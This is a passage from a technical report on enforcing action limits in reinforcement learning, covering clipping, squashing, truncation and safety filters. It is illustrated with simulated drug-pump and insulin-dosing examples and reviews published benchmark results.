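With clipping, the policy may sample a dose of 23 mg/h while the pump delivers the limit of 20 mg/h, and training then pairs the probability of 23 with the outcome of 20. Fujita and Maeda (2018) proved in *Clipped Action Policy Gradient* that the ordinary gradient estimate is still unbiased when the environment does the clipping. In *Proximal Policy Optimization with Continuous Bounded Action Space via the Beta Distribution*, Petrazzini and Antonelo (2021) repeated an earlier argument that the mismatch biases the gradient. Their formula for the bias contains the difference between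 the value of the limit and the value of the action beyond it. These values are equal because the patient receives 20 mg/h in both cases, so the bias is zero.

Williams, Schlossman and colleagues (2021) point out in *Trajectory Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning in High-Level Action Spaces* that the estimate becomes biased if the software also uses the clipped number to compute the probability. Suppose the mean has reached 20 mg/h and each mg/h delivered earns 1 unit of reward. Raising the mean by 1 mg/h raises the average delivered rate by 0.5, because only half the draws are below the cap. The estimate from the original draws correctly averages 0.5. If the software records every draw above 20 as 20, the estimate averages −2.2, and training lowers the mean when it should raise it. Subtracting the average reward first, a common way to reduce noise, brings the estimate to 0.34, which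 has the right sign but is still too small.

The remedy is to store the original sampled action. *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that Stable-Baselines3 does this and clips only the copy it sends to the environment.

The ordinary estimate is noisier than it needs to be, though. For the example policy, draws of 20.1 and 26 deliver the same dose, but training weights their rewards by 0.9 and 1.56. Fujita and Maeda's correction replaces the probability of the individual draw with the total probability of reaching the cap, so the log-probability becomes

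log(1 − F(20))

Both draws then get a weight of 0.99. The estimate's average stays the same and its variance falls. Fujita and Maeda tested the correction on ten simulated robot tasks, with 50 training runs per method. It significantly improved learning on seven tasks with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that restricts how far each update can move the policy. The correction helps little when few draws pass the limit, as in the example. It also assumes that the reward depends only on the delivered rate. If designers penalise proposals above the cap, they need the original draw's probability for that penalty.

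Petrazzini and Antonelo's Beta policies learned better than clipped Gaussians, averaging 274 points against 219 on a simulated moon landing, with five training runs each. Lower variance or better behavior near the limits could explain the gain, but bias in the ordinary estimate cannot.

### What truncation does to the gradient

The correct gradient for a truncated policy is the gradient of log N(u) minus the gradient of log Z, because Z changes with the mean. Suppose the mean is 20 mg/h and every rate earns a reward of 1, so training should not move the mean. All truncated draws are below 20, so the gradient of log N(u) alone averages −0.27 and training lowers the mean. Subtracting the gradient of log Z brings the average to zero. With a mean of 12 mg/h, the error is only −0.004, so leaving out Z matters most when the mean is close to the cap.

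In *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions*, first released in November 2025, Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2026) measured how much this correction matters. They compared it with the approach in earlier work, which truncated the draws but trained with the probabilities of the original Gaussian. The three simulated tasks were reaching a goal past obstacles in two dimensions, doing the same in three dimensions, and steadying a small quadrotor. In the obstacle tasks, reaching the goal scored 100 points and a collision scored −100. They used PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC), which trains the policy by following the critic's slope and also rewards randomness, with ten runs for each algorithm.

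When each action had its own lower and upper limit, as the pump's rate does, exact probabilities worked much better than the original ones. In the two-dimensional obstacle task, policies trained with exact probabilities earned high returns, while the others struggled to learn. In three dimensions, neither PPO nor SAC learned with the original probabilities. On the quadrotor, PPO with the original probabilities improved at first and then failed, and SAC never learned. Exact probabilities gave PPO its highest returns there and SAC some of its highest.

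The evidence is less clear when a limit links several actions, such as a ceiling on the combined effect of two sedatives. Z then has no simple formula, so Stolz and colleagues approximated it by replacing the permitted set with a box. Using a box drawn around the set often gave the highest returns, even though it estimated Z less accurately than the alternatives. On the quadrotor with PPO, ignoring Z did slightly better than any of the approximations. The study supports computing Z correctly, but it did not compare truncation with clipping, tanh or Beta policies, so it does not support choosing truncation over them.

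Sampling can also become slow. A simple way to truncate is to redraw until a rate falls within the limits, but if the mean drifts to 32 mg/h, only about one draw in 32,000 falls within them. The formula with F⁻¹ avoids redrawing for a single rate. For linked actions, Stolz and colleagues stop after a set number of failed draws (100 in their timing test) and switch to a random walk inside the permitted set.

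### When the mean drifts past the cap

Even an unbiased gradient can push the mean of a clipped policy far beyond the cap. Suppose again that each mg/h delivered earns 1 unit of reward. Raising the mean by 1 mg/h adds 0.5 to the average reward when the mean is 20, and 0.02 when it is 26. The gradient shrinks but never changes sign, so the mean keeps rising. When the mean reaches 26 mg/h, 98% of draws deliver exactly 20, so the policy rarely delivers a lower rate. If later experience shows that a lower rate is better, the mean has to fall several mg/h before the delivered rates change much.

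Williams and colleagues call this action windup, after a fault in which a feedback controller keeps accumulating error while a motor or valve is at its limit. They point out that squashing does not prevent it. In the pump's formula, doubling the inner value from 3 to 6 raises the rate only from 19.95 to 19.9999 mg/h. The rate changes by 9.6 mg/h per unit of inner value when it is 12 mg/h, by 1.9 when it is 19, and by 0.2 when it is 19.9. Any gradient that passes through tanh shrinks by the same factor.

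For this reason, *FastDSAC* (2026), which trains humanoid robots, drops tanh and bounds the Gaussian's mean instead. Sampled actions can still exceed the cap, so such a policy also needs clipping.

How much the weak gradient matters in practice is less certain. *Unthrottling the Tanh Jacobian in SAC* (Shamass, 2026) tested SAC on a simulated cart that has to stop at a target as quickly as possible, for which the best thrust is always at one limit or the other. If a weak gradient kept policies away from the limits, it should have lowered the score on this task. But over ten runs, ordinary SAC averaged −31.6, against about −30.3 for the best possible controller. Adding back the gradient that tanh removes made the policy use near-maximum thrust in 99% of steps, and its score fell to −195.5 because it did not learn when to reverse. The experiment shows that a squashed policy can reach a limit,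 but it is weaker evidence about whether a policy that has settled at a limit by mistake can leave it.

A soft penalty on the mean can reduce windup while the hard cap continues to guarantee the dose. Williams and colleagues scale the mean so that the limits are −1 and 1, then charge

c × max(0, |mean| − 0.9)²

For the pump, this penalizes a mean below 1 or above 19 mg/h. Training doubles c when the average violation is well above its target and halves c when the violation is well below the target. The penalty increased the average reward in a simulated space-shuttle re-entry.

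Geiß, Al-Hafez and colleagues (2024), in *Exciting Action*, found a similar benefit from keeping a Gaussian policy's mean within the limits. They trained a simulated humanoid with 92 muscles to walk and run, with 15 training runs per method, and the best method of this kind added about 200 points to the running score, out of a possible 1,000. Replacing the ordinary Gaussian with a squashed or Beta policy brought no improvement.

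### Why policies settle at the cap

Sometimes the cap really is the best action for the reward the designers chose. Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, explain this with a standard result from optimal control. For the pump, let p be the value of raising the drug level by 1 mg/L and c(u) the cost of using rate u. The part of the objective that depends on the rate is

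pu/V − c(u)

Without a penalty on drug use, this is a straight line, so its highest point is at one of the limits, 20 mg/h when p is positive and zero when p is negative. Engineers call this bang-bang control. A quadratic penalty bends the line, and the best rate is then usually between the limits.

The earlier reward −(C − 6)² does not penalize the dose itself. For a typical patient with no drug in the body, the best plan under a 20 mg/h cap is to infuse at the cap for about nine hours, until the level reaches 6 mg/L, and then hold 12 mg/h. At the target, p is zero, so the rule above no longer forces the rate to a limit. If the reward counts only pain relief, p may stay positive as long as the patient feels any pain, and the policy would then stay at the cap.

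Seyde and colleagues replaced the Gaussian in four learning algorithms with a policy that could choose only the minimum or maximum action. It performed about as well on most of the simulated robot tasks. Ordinary Gaussian policies also learned to use mostly extreme actions on several tasks. Penalising large actions reduced this, but could also discourage the exploration the policies needed to learn.

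The usual way to encourage exploration, an entropy bonus that rewards randomness, can also push policies to the limits. The entropy of a Gaussian depends on its standard deviation but not on its mean. A policy with a mean of 26 mg/h and a standard deviation of 3 mg/h delivers 20 mg/h almost every time, yet it earns the same bonus as the example policy. Geiß and colleagues saw the mean of their humanoid's policy move far outside the limits while the policy's entropy stayed high.

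In August 2026, He and colleagues tested whether it helps to measure entropy after squashing. The entropy bonus then has a gradient of −2E[tanh(x)] with respect to the inner mean, which pulls the mean back towards the middle of the range. They first used PPO to train a clipped Gaussian policy to make a simulated skeleton with 80 leg muscles walk. The policy placed 89% of its muscle commands within 5% of a limit, which for the pump would mean below 1 or above 19 mg/h. With the randomness removed, 84% of commands were still that close to a limit, and 82% of the policy's means lay outside the limits, so randomness was only part of the cause. A Beta policy placed 15% of its commands near a limit and earned a somewhat higher reward, so the task did not require extreme commands.

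They then trained tanh policies on the walking task and on a simulated dog that learns to stand, with three runs for each version.

| Entropy bonus | Walking: actions near a limit | Walking: reward | Dog: actions near a limit | Dog: reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before squashing | 71.4% | 13,829 | 45.6% | 471 |
| None | 29.8% | 16,011 | 23.6% | 464 |
| After squashing | 18.8% | 15,539 | 5.3% | 594 |

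Measuring entropy after squashing kept actions furthest from the limits on both tasks, but it earned the highest reward only on the dog task. Two direct penalties on the mean left even fewer of the dog's actions near a limit (0.2% and 2.5%), but earned rewards of only 484 and 465. Fewer extreme actions therefore did not reliably mean a better policy. With three runs per version, the differences in reward are less certain than the differences in where the actions fell.

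There is no medical reason to pull doses towards the middle of the pump's range. The middle is 10 mg/h, but the patient who clears the drug slowly reaches the target at 4.8 mg/h.

He and colleagues also found that turning off sampling can lower a policy's score. On the walking task, the policy trained with entropy measured before squashing scored 13,829 with sampling but only 899 when it always used its mean. The version without a bonus fell from 16,011 to 9,154. On the dog task, turning off sampling made little difference. Designers who plan to use the mean in patients should therefore test the policy with sampling turned off.

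### When the cap becomes the usual dose

If a policy could settle at the cap, the cap has to be safe for an entire course of treatment. A cap of 20 mg/h leaves no margin for error in the typical patient. For a patient whose clearance is unknown, the fixed cap has to be the robust cap of 8 mg/h.

A rate that is safe for an hour is not suitable as a fixed cap. For example, the typical patient's hourly cap is 96 mg/h when the drug level is 6 mg/L, but holding that rate indefinitely would raise the level to 48 mg/L. A simple check before training is to simulate every patient in the stated range with the pump running constantly at the cap. If any patient reaches a toxic level, the cap is too high, however rarely the designers expect the policy to use it.

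### Choosing a method

Clipping is the simplest choice for a policy-gradient method such as PPO, because it works with an ordinary Gaussian and existing software. The software should store the draws from before clipping. Fujita and Maeda's correction is worth adding if many draws exceed the cap, and a penalty on the mean is worth adding if the mean drifts above the cap.

Tanh suits SAC and similar methods because they train the policy using gradients from the critic, which clipping would block for actions beyond the cap. SAC also computes entropy after squashing by default, whereas PPO software often computes it before, so PPO users should check which their software does.

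Beta policies are still in use. *SOMA* (2026) applies one to a four-legged robot to stop probability from piling up at the limits. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends them when the limits are central to the problem, but warns that the calculations need care when α or β is very small or an action is close to a limit. For dosing, Beta policies make most sense when the best rates lie well inside the range.

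Truncation keeps the Gaussian's shape without a spike at the cap. It is a reasonable choice for a single rate, where the normalizing constant Z has an exact formula, but not if the software omits Z during training.

With any of these methods, designers should measure how often the trained policy doses near the cap, once with sampling on and once with it off. If it often doses near the cap only with sampling on, reducing the randomness may be enough. If it still does so with sampling off, the policy has learned to choose doses near the cap, and the designers need to check the reward, the entropy bonus and the position of the mean.

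## Enforcing a cap that depends on the patient's state

For the typical patient, the hourly cap is 96 mg/h when the drug level is 6 mg/L, 39 mg/h at 9 mg/L and 20 mg/h at the toxic level of 10 mg/L. A policy restricted to 0–20 mg/h would be safe at all these levels, but it could never give the higher rates that are safe at the lower ones. If the policy can instead output any rate up to the pump's maximum of 200 mg/h, a safety filter has to bring each rate within the cap for that hour.

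### Replacement, projection and masking

Krasowski and colleagues distinguish three ways to do this. In the formulas below, x is the patient's state, u is the rate the policy proposes, v is the rate the pump delivers, and S(x) is the safe action set.

Replacement leaves safe proposals alone and swaps each unsafe one for a substitute ψ(x) that does not depend on the proposal:

v = u if u is in S(x), otherwise v = ψ(x)

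The substitute can be a fixed fallback, such as stopping the pump, or a random draw from S(x).

Projection delivers the safe action closest to the proposal:

v = the member of S(x) that minimises ‖v − u‖

For a single drug this is just clipping to the current cap.

Masking lets the policy choose only among safe actions. The simplest version shrinks the full range of actions onto the safe range:

v = v_min + (u − u_min)(v_max − v_min)/(u_max − u_min)

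For the pump, v = u × cap/200, so the policy effectively chooses a percentage of the current cap. The table shows what each method delivers to the typical patient at 9 mg/L.

| Proposal | Replacement with zero | Random replacement | Projection | Masking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 mg/h | 20 mg/h | 20 mg/h | 20 mg/h | 3.9 mg/h |
| 40 mg/h | 0 | anything from 0 to 39 mg/h | 39 mg/h | 7.8 mg/h |
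| 190 mg/h | 0 | anything from 0 to 39 mg/h | 39 mg/h | 37 mg/h |

Replacing an unsafe proposal with zero stops the infusion even if the proposal was only 1 mg/h too high. Random replacement may help a policy explore in a simulator, but it would give patients doses that vary for no medical reason. Masking changes safe proposals too, so the same output gives different doses at different drug levels. To deliver 12 mg/h, the policy must output 25 when the level is 6 mg/L and about 62 when it is 9 mg/L. The truncated policies described earlier are another form of masking, with limits that can move.

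### Two drugs with a joint limit

Suppose the pump gives two sedatives, A and B, that both slow breathing, and each milligram of B has twice the effect of a milligram of A. The limit on their rates is

u_A + 2u_B ≤ 20

Now the safe range for each drug depends on the rate of the other, so the filter can't clip them separately. Say the policy proposes 16 mg/h of A and 7 mg/h of B. The combined effect is 30, which is 10 too high. The shortest way back to the limit is at right angles to it, along the direction (1, 2) given by the limit's coefficients. Moving back t times that direction lowers the combined effect by t(1² + 2²) = 5t, so t has to be 2:

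(16, 7) − 2 × (1, 2) = (14, 3)

In general, for a limit n·u ≤ b, the projection is

v = u − max(0, (n·u − b)/(n·n)) n

Rates can't be negative either, and this formula doesn't enforce that. For a proposal of (30, 1), it gives −3.8 mg/h of B. The closest pair that meets both conditions is (20, 0). With many limits, software has to find the closest point by solving an optimisation problem.

The reduced doses depend on the units. If the software records B in tenths of a milligram, the same proposal of 16 and 7 mg/h is cut to 6.4 mg/h of A and 6.8 mg/h of B. Almost the whole cut now falls on A, whereas before B lost more than half its dose. Both results are within the limit, but they are different treatments. Designers should choose the scale on medical grounds, for example by measuring each rate as a share of the drug's usual dose.

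An alternative that needs less computation is to move the proposal towards a point c well inside the safe set and stop as soon as it is safe. *Benchmarking Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Robotics Control with Action Constraints* (Kasaura, Miura and colleagues, 2023) tested this method, called α-projection. Let c be 4 mg/h of A and 3 mg/h of B, which has a combined effect of 10. The proposal's effect is 30, so the limit of 20 is halfway between the two effects, and the pump delivers the midpoint of the two doses, (10, 5). If the limits are linear and c is known, one formula gives the result without optimisation.

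Kasaura and colleagues also proposed radial squashing, which applies tanh along the same line:

v = c + tanh(r)(b − c)

Here b is the point where the line from c through the proposal crosses the limit, and r is the distance from c to the proposal divided by the distance from c to b. In the example, r is 2, which gives about (9.8, 4.9). Like masking, radial squashing changes safe proposals. A proposal of (10, 5) becomes (8.6, 4.5).

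### Many proposals, one dose

With projection, proposals of 40 and 190 mg/h at 9 mg/L both deliver 39 mg/h. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. They prove that all unsafe proposals on a line at right angles to the limit lead to the same executed action, and hence to the same reward and next state. In the two-drug example, (15, 5), (16, 7) and (20, 15) all become (14, 3). The overlap is worse at a corner of the safe set, where even proposals that do not lie on one line, such as (25, 0), (30, 1) and (40, 10), all become (20, 0).

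An accurate critic therefore gives all these proposals the same value, and the reward doesn't reflect that (15, 5) was closer to being safe than (20, 15). Nothing pushes the policy back towards the limit, so it can drift further away.

The filter still prevents an overdose, but drift can cause the patient to miss the target concentration. A neural network tends to give similar outputs in similar states, so a policy that has drifted to 190 mg/h at 9 mg/L may also output 190 mg/h at 6 mg/L, where the right rate is 12 mg/h. The filter would cut that to 96 mg/h, and an hour later the patient's concentration would be 10 mg/L instead of the target.

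α-projection reduces the overlap but does not remove it. It turns (15, 5) into (11.3, 4.3) and (16, 7) into (10, 5), so training can tell them apart. But (22, 9) lies on the same line from c as (16, 7) and also becomes (10, 5). With one drug, α-projection is the same as clipping and has no advantage. Radial squashing gives every proposal a different result, although the differences become tiny far from c.

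### Where the filter sits during training

Developers can treat the filter as part of the environment, which leaves the learning algorithm unchanged. When the policy proposes (16, 7), the critic learns the value of that proposal, and neither needs information about the filter.

The alternative is to treat the filter as the last layer of the policy. The critic then learns the value of the executed pair (14, 3). To update the policy, training applies the chain rule, multiplying the critic's gradient by the filter's Jacobian, the table of how the executed rates change with the proposed ones. For the limit on A and B, each row below shows how one executed rate responds to a small change in each proposed rate.

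| | Proposed A | Proposed B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Executed A | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| Executed B | −0.4 | 0.2 |

If the policy raises A by 1 and B by 2, the executed rates change by 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 and −0.4 + 0.4 = 0. Training can still shift the balance between the drugs along the limit, but it gets no gradient in the direction that would bring the proposal back to it. At the corner (20, 0) all the sensitivities are zero, and so is the single sensitivity when there is only one drug and it is above its cap.

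Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best policy earns the same reward whether the filter is part of the environment or built into the policy. They also prove that an algorithm learns identically under both arrangements if its policy draws actions at random and its critic estimates only the value of a state, as in A2C (advantage actor-critic). The critic's estimate does not depend on whether the software treats (16, 7) or (14, 3) as the action, so two runs that start from the same parameters make the same updates throughout. Their analysis does not cover PPO or SAC, which modify the basic policy gradient.

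The arrangements do differ for an algorithm such as TD3, whose policy outputs a single action and follows the critic's slope. With the filter in the environment, a perfect critic would be flat beyond the limit, but a real critic's errors can leave some slope for the policy to follow. With the filter in the policy, the zeros in the Jacobian are exact and affect every update, however accurate the critic is.

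Markgraf and colleagues compared the arrangements on four tasks, training each version seven times: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor, steering around three obstacles, and running a building's battery and heat pump. With A2C, the results were identical, as the theorem predicts. With TD3, building the filter into the policy worked slightly better on the pendulum but clearly worse on the other three tasks, partly because several runs never converged.

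### A small penalty on the correction

The usual remedy is to charge the policy for the size of the filter's correction:

reward − w‖u − v‖²

Suppose each mg/h delivered at 9 mg/L is worth 1 unit of reward. Above the cap of 39 mg/h, a higher proposal delivers no more drug but incurs a larger penalty, so the best proposal is 39 mg/h for any penalty weight w above zero. Without the filter, the best rate at w = 0.1 would be 44 mg/h. Because the filter enforces the cap, the penalty only has to push proposals back towards the safe set, and a badly chosen weight can lose reward but cannot cause an overdose.

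The penalty should still be small. A Gaussian policy is penalized whenever a sample exceeds the cap, so the penalty favors a mean further below the cap. With a standard deviation of 3 mg/h, the best mean in this example is about 40 mg/h at w = 0.1 and about 37 mg/h at w = 1. The critic also propagates the penalty to earlier decisions, so the policy may avoid drug levels at which the filter often intervenes, even when those levels are best for the patient.

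If the filter is built into the policy, a penalty in the reward does not help, because its gradient would pass through the same Jacobian and vanish. Earlier researchers instead added the squared correction directly to the policy's training loss. This pulls unsafe proposals back only as far as the limit and does not account for later consequences. Markgraf and colleagues propose a penalty critic, a separate network that estimates all future corrections from the original proposal. Its gradient does not pass through the filter and can move the policy into the interior of the safe set.

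They tried four weights from 0.1 to 2. The table gives TD3's average return at each method's best weight. Returns closer to zero are better.

| Task | Filter in environment | With reward penalty | Filter in policy | With squared correction | With penalty critic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
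| Obstacles | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Building | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Both remedies improved the built-in filter on every task, and at least one of them always matched or beat the reward penalty in Markgraf and colleagues' statistical tests. Choosing the best of four weights after the fact makes all the penalised versions look somewhat better than they are. The built-in filter took about 4 to 12 times as long to train because the software had to compute sensitivities for every example, while the reward penalty added no time.

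The reward penalty was less reliable with TD3. On the quadrotor, a weight of 2 reduced the filter's interventions from 194 to 46 per run and improved the return. In the building, a weight of 1 eliminated interventions but lowered the return from −16.1 to −23.1. On the pendulum, a weight of 2 lowered the return from −11.5 to −45.5. A policy can avoid interventions by being too cautious, so a low intervention rate is not enough to show that the policy is good.

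With A2C, the choice of weight mattered even more. On the pendulum, the return was −177 without a penalty, −25 at a weight of 0.5 and −156 at a weight of 2. On the obstacle task, every weight lowered the return. Penalising the squared correction of the policy's mean made the pendulum results much less sensitive to the weight, with returns between −8.0 and −7.1 at all four weights. For a pump with one drug, this means penalising a policy mean above the current cap, much as Williams and colleagues did with fixed limits.

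### What earlier benchmarks found

Before this analysis, researchers had mostly compared filters by experiment, and their results seem to conflict. Krasowski and colleagues tested all three methods on a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor that had to hover at a fixed point. They used five learning algorithms, two of which chose from a list of actions, and trained each combination ten times. None of the filtered policies broke the safety limits. On the quadrotor, unfiltered PPO, TD3 and SAC with continuous actions still broke them in about 95% of steps after training.

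Random replacement had the highest training reward, averaged over the five algorithms. The results are more mixed for the trained policies with continuous actions. These are their average rewards on the quadrotor without a penalty. Values closer to zero are again better.

| Filter | PPO | TD3 | SAC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random replacement | −0.39 | −0.19 | −0.15 |
| Replacement with a fallback | −0.27 | −0.26 | −0.21 |
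| Projection | −0.31 | −0.25 | −0.20 |
| None | −0.86 | −0.90 | −0.88 |

Masking scored −0.43 with PPO but −0.16 with TD3, where it beat every other filter. Random replacement had its largest lead over projection (−0.13 against −0.34) when PPO chose from a list of actions, so that lead is only weak evidence about continuous doses.

Krasowski and colleagues also found that penalizing interventions gave the best results on average. With PPO and random replacement, the penalty raised the quadrotor reward from −0.39 to −0.28 and cut the intervention rate from 23% to 10%. Recording the executed action instead of the proposed one lowered the reward to −0.43 and raised the intervention rate to 86%. PPO is designed to train on actions sampled from its own policy, but the substituted actions come from outside it.

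In *Excluding the Irrelevant*, Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024) then extended masking from boxes to other convex shapes, which joint limits usually require. Their ray mask shrinks every action towards the centre of the safe set, in proportion to how much smaller the safe set is than the full action set in that direction. Their generator mask describes the safe set as a centre plus a weighted sum of fixed directions and lets the policy choose the weights. A third mask truncates the policy's Gaussian distribution to the safe set. They trained PPO ten times each with the three masks, with random replacement and with no filter.

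| Filter | Seeker | 2D quadrotor | 3D quadrotor | Walking robot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | −71.0 | −0.80 | −1.00 | 1 |
| Random replacement | −60.2 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 235 |
| Ray mask | −20.5 | −0.26 | −0.63 | 1,942 |
| Generator mask | 18.6 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 1,444 |
| Truncated Gaussian | −13.7 | −0.23 | −0.66 | not tested |

Replacement did as well as masking on the 2D quadrotor, the task closest to Krasowski and colleagues' benchmark. It failed on Seeker, where an agent has to get around an obstacle to reach a goal. In ten plotted test runs, no agent with replacement reached the goal, although such agents often had during training. Stolz and colleagues attribute the difference to turning off random sampling for the tests.

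The tasks probably matter too, because replacing an action discards the direction the agent proposed. A quadrotor's safe set surrounds the point where it should hover, so almost any safe action is acceptable. Losing the direction hurts performance much more in Seeker, where a random safe action may point away from the goal and the agent needs a consistent series of moves to get past the obstacle.

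Whether an arbitrary safe action is good enough explains the results on all four tasks better than the size of the safe set does. Stolz and colleagues suggest that masking has the advantage when the safe set is a large part of the action range. The safe set averaged 70% of the range in Seeker and 28% and 25% on the quadrotors. But it was only about 8% on the walking robot, where masking still did far better than replacement.

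Once the typical patient is at 6 mg/L, the right rate is far below the cap, so the filter should rarely matter. But when the level is low and the patient needs the drug quickly, the best dose may be at the cap, and random replacement would often deliver much less. Stolz and colleagues did not test projection, so their results do not show whether masking would beat clipping for a pump.

Kasaura and colleagues made the broadest comparison, testing 13 algorithms on four simulated robots under various limits on torque and power. They trained each combination ten times. The table gives average rewards (higher is better) for seven of the algorithms on three of the tasks.

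| Method | Robot arm | Running robot | Walking robot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TD3, projection, critic trained on executed actions | −4.7 | 6,062 | 856 |
| TD3, projection, critic trained on proposals | 17.8 | 8,255 | 3,959 |
| The same with a penalty | 19.7 | 8,475 | 4,102 |
| TD3, α-projection | 18.5 | 9,165 | 3,377 |
| TD3, radial squashing | 18.8 | 8,736 | 3,467 |
| SAC, projection, critic trained on proposals, penalty | 19.5 | 9,973 | 4,127 |
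| SAC, radial squashing | 15.7 | 7,904 | 3,961 |

The weakest method trains the critic on executed actions but updates the policy as if there were no filter. The policy update then depends on the critic's estimates for proposals such as 190 mg/h at 9 mg/L, which are unreliable because the pump never delivered those doses and the critic was never trained on them. Training the critic on proposals avoids this problem and needs no special software. Kasaura and colleagues recommend it as a starting point, especially with a penalty. Moving proposals towards an interior point performed about as well as differentiating through a projection and took much less time. However, radial squashing with SAC failed on one robot arm task, scoring −2.3 where projection with a penalty scored 18.5.

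Later work changed two of these conclusions. Kasaura and colleagues found that differentiating through the projection did not beat the simple approach. Markgraf and colleagues confirmed this for the plain version with TD3, but showed that adding a well-chosen correction term can make differentiating through the projection competitive or better, though it takes a lot of computing time. In 2024, Stolz and colleagues left the normalising constant out of the gradient for their truncated Gaussian and suspected that this slowed its learning. The 2026 study of truncated policies supported that suspicion, at least for actions with separate limits.

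All these experiments used simulated machines. For one drug, they support clipping to the current cap inside the environment, training on the proposed doses, and testing a few small penalties. Differentiating through the filter is harder to justify for one drug because the filter's gradient is zero above the cap. For several drugs with a joint limit, α-projection or a ray mask is worth comparing with projection.

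### Filters that learn the safety model

So far, the filter's cap has come from a model whose errors the designers can bound. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, instead learned the model from data. They trained a neural network to predict how each action changes a safety measurement, using records of randomly chosen actions:

next measurement ≈ current measurement + g(x)·u

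Here g(x) is the network's estimate of how strongly each action affects the measurement in state x. Because the prediction is linear in the action, the filter can use the same formula as the two-drug projection, with g(x) in place of (1, 2). The formula is fast but assumes that at most one limit is active at a time.

The executed action always satisfies the learned limit, but the patient is safe only if that limit is right. For the typical patient at 6 mg/L, each mg/h raises the level an hour later by about 0.048 mg/L. If the network underestimates that effect by 20%, the filter allows 120 mg/h instead of 96, and the level reaches 11.1 mg/L, which is above the toxic level. Krasowski and colleagues therefore class this method with those that offer probabilistic guarantees, not hard ones.

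Suitable data are also scarce in medicine, because researchers cannot give patients random doses and records contain few of the very large doses for which the filter matters most. Designers can restore a hard guarantee if they can bound the network's error and subtract that bound from the limit. The guarantee then depends on the bound, which a good average fit cannot establish.

*POLICEd RL*, by Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr (2024), builds the safety condition into the policy so that no filter has to correct its actions. Designers choose a buffer zone just before the limit, such as levels from 9 to 10 mg/L. They constrain the neural network's output to be a straight-line function of the state inside the buffer and leave it unconstrained elsewhere. Training continues until the policy pushes the system away from the limit at every corner of the buffer. If the system's behaviour is close enough to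 linear there, checking the corners proves that the policy pushes the system away from the limit throughout the buffer.

For the typical patient, the buffer has two corners, at 9 mg/L and 10 mg/L. Suppose the policy gives 16 mg/h at the first and 12 mg/h at the second. The drug level then falls by 0.1 mg/L per hour at 9 mg/L and by 0.4 mg/L per hour at 10 mg/L. Because the policy and the drug model are both linear in the level, the level also falls everywhere between the corners. If the infusion were adjusted continuously, the level could therefore never rise past 10 mg/L.

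The method works without the system's equations, but it requires a bound on how far the system departs from linear behaviour in the buffer. If designers estimate that bound from data and get it wrong, the proof fails, as it does for a learned filter. The method can also fail because the policy makes decisions only once an hour. At 200 mg/h, a patient at 8.9 mg/L, just outside the buffer, would reach 17.6 mg/L in one hour without the policy making a decision inside the buffer. The buffer has to be wider than the largest possible rise between decisions, or the pump needs the hourly cap as well.

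### When the filter has no answer

A projection formula takes almost no time to compute, but an optimisation with many drugs and limits can miss its deadline or fail. Krasowski and colleagues found projection hard to use in practice because small numerical errors made solvable problems appear to have no solution. Projection also tends to leave the system at the edge of the safe set, with little room for the next decision. For example, after an hour at the typical patient's cap of 96 mg/h, the next hour's cap is only 20 mg/h. Krasowski and colleagues suggest that researchers study projecting to a point slightly inside the limit.

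The software should therefore compute a fallback before it starts the optimisation. If any reduction in dose is safe, the fallback can be both proposed doses scaled down by the same factor. For 16 mg/h of A and 7 mg/h of B, multiplying both by 20/30 meets the limit exactly and gives about 10.7 and 4.7 mg/h. If too little drug is also dangerous, the fallback has to be a suitable maintenance dose.

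Repeating the last dose is a poor default. If the pump has just given the typical patient 96 mg/h and the level has risen to 10 mg/L, another hour at that rate would raise it to 13.6 mg/L. For the same reason, a predictive filter that falls back on its previous plan must use that plan's next step.

The software should check every dose against the original limit before the pump delivers it, whatever method produced the dose. This check is much easier than the optimisation. For A and B, it takes one multiplication, one addition and one comparison. Giving the solver a slightly tighter limit, such as 19.99 instead of 20, prevents rounding errors from causing false alarms.

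Sometimes the safe set really is empty, for instance because a sensor fault let the level pass 10 mg/L or the patient falls outside the modelled range. No filter can then keep its guarantee, and the software should report this instead of returning the closest number. If only high levels are dangerous, the pump should stop and alert the staff. If both high and low levels are dangerous, clinicians have to decide in advance which limit matters more, so that the controller can give the least harmful dose while it alerts the staff.

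## How limits and penalties performed in insulin dosing

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to take it for life. They usually aim to keep glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL. Insulin is hard to limit because both too little and too much are dangerous, and because its effect is delayed. Insulin infused under the skin has its peak effect about an hour after the dose.

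Because insulin acts slowly, people and controllers may give a second dose before the first has finished working, which doctors call stacking. By a common rule of thumb, one extra unit eventually lowers glucose by 1,800/45 = 40 mg/dL in a person who uses 45 units of insulin a day. Lowering it from 260 to 120 mg/dL takes 3.5 units. An hour after that dose, the reading is 220 because only one unit's worth has acted. A controller that uses only the reading gives another 2.5 units. The six units together would lower glucose by 240 mg/dL, to 20, which can kill.

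The remedy is to keep track of insulin on board, the part of earlier doses that has yet to act. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, calculate it as

IOB(t) = Σ b_k K(t − k)

where b_k is the dose given at time k and K is the fraction still active after the time since then. In the example, 2.5 units are still on board after an hour. They will lower glucose by the remaining 100 mg/dL, so the right second dose is zero.

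Researchers usually report time in range, the share of time glucose is between 70 and 180 mg/dL, and time below range, the share below 70. Common clinical targets are at least 70% in range and less than 4% below. The studies in the next five parts tested their learned controllers only on simulated patients or past records.

### A penalty with a cap behind it

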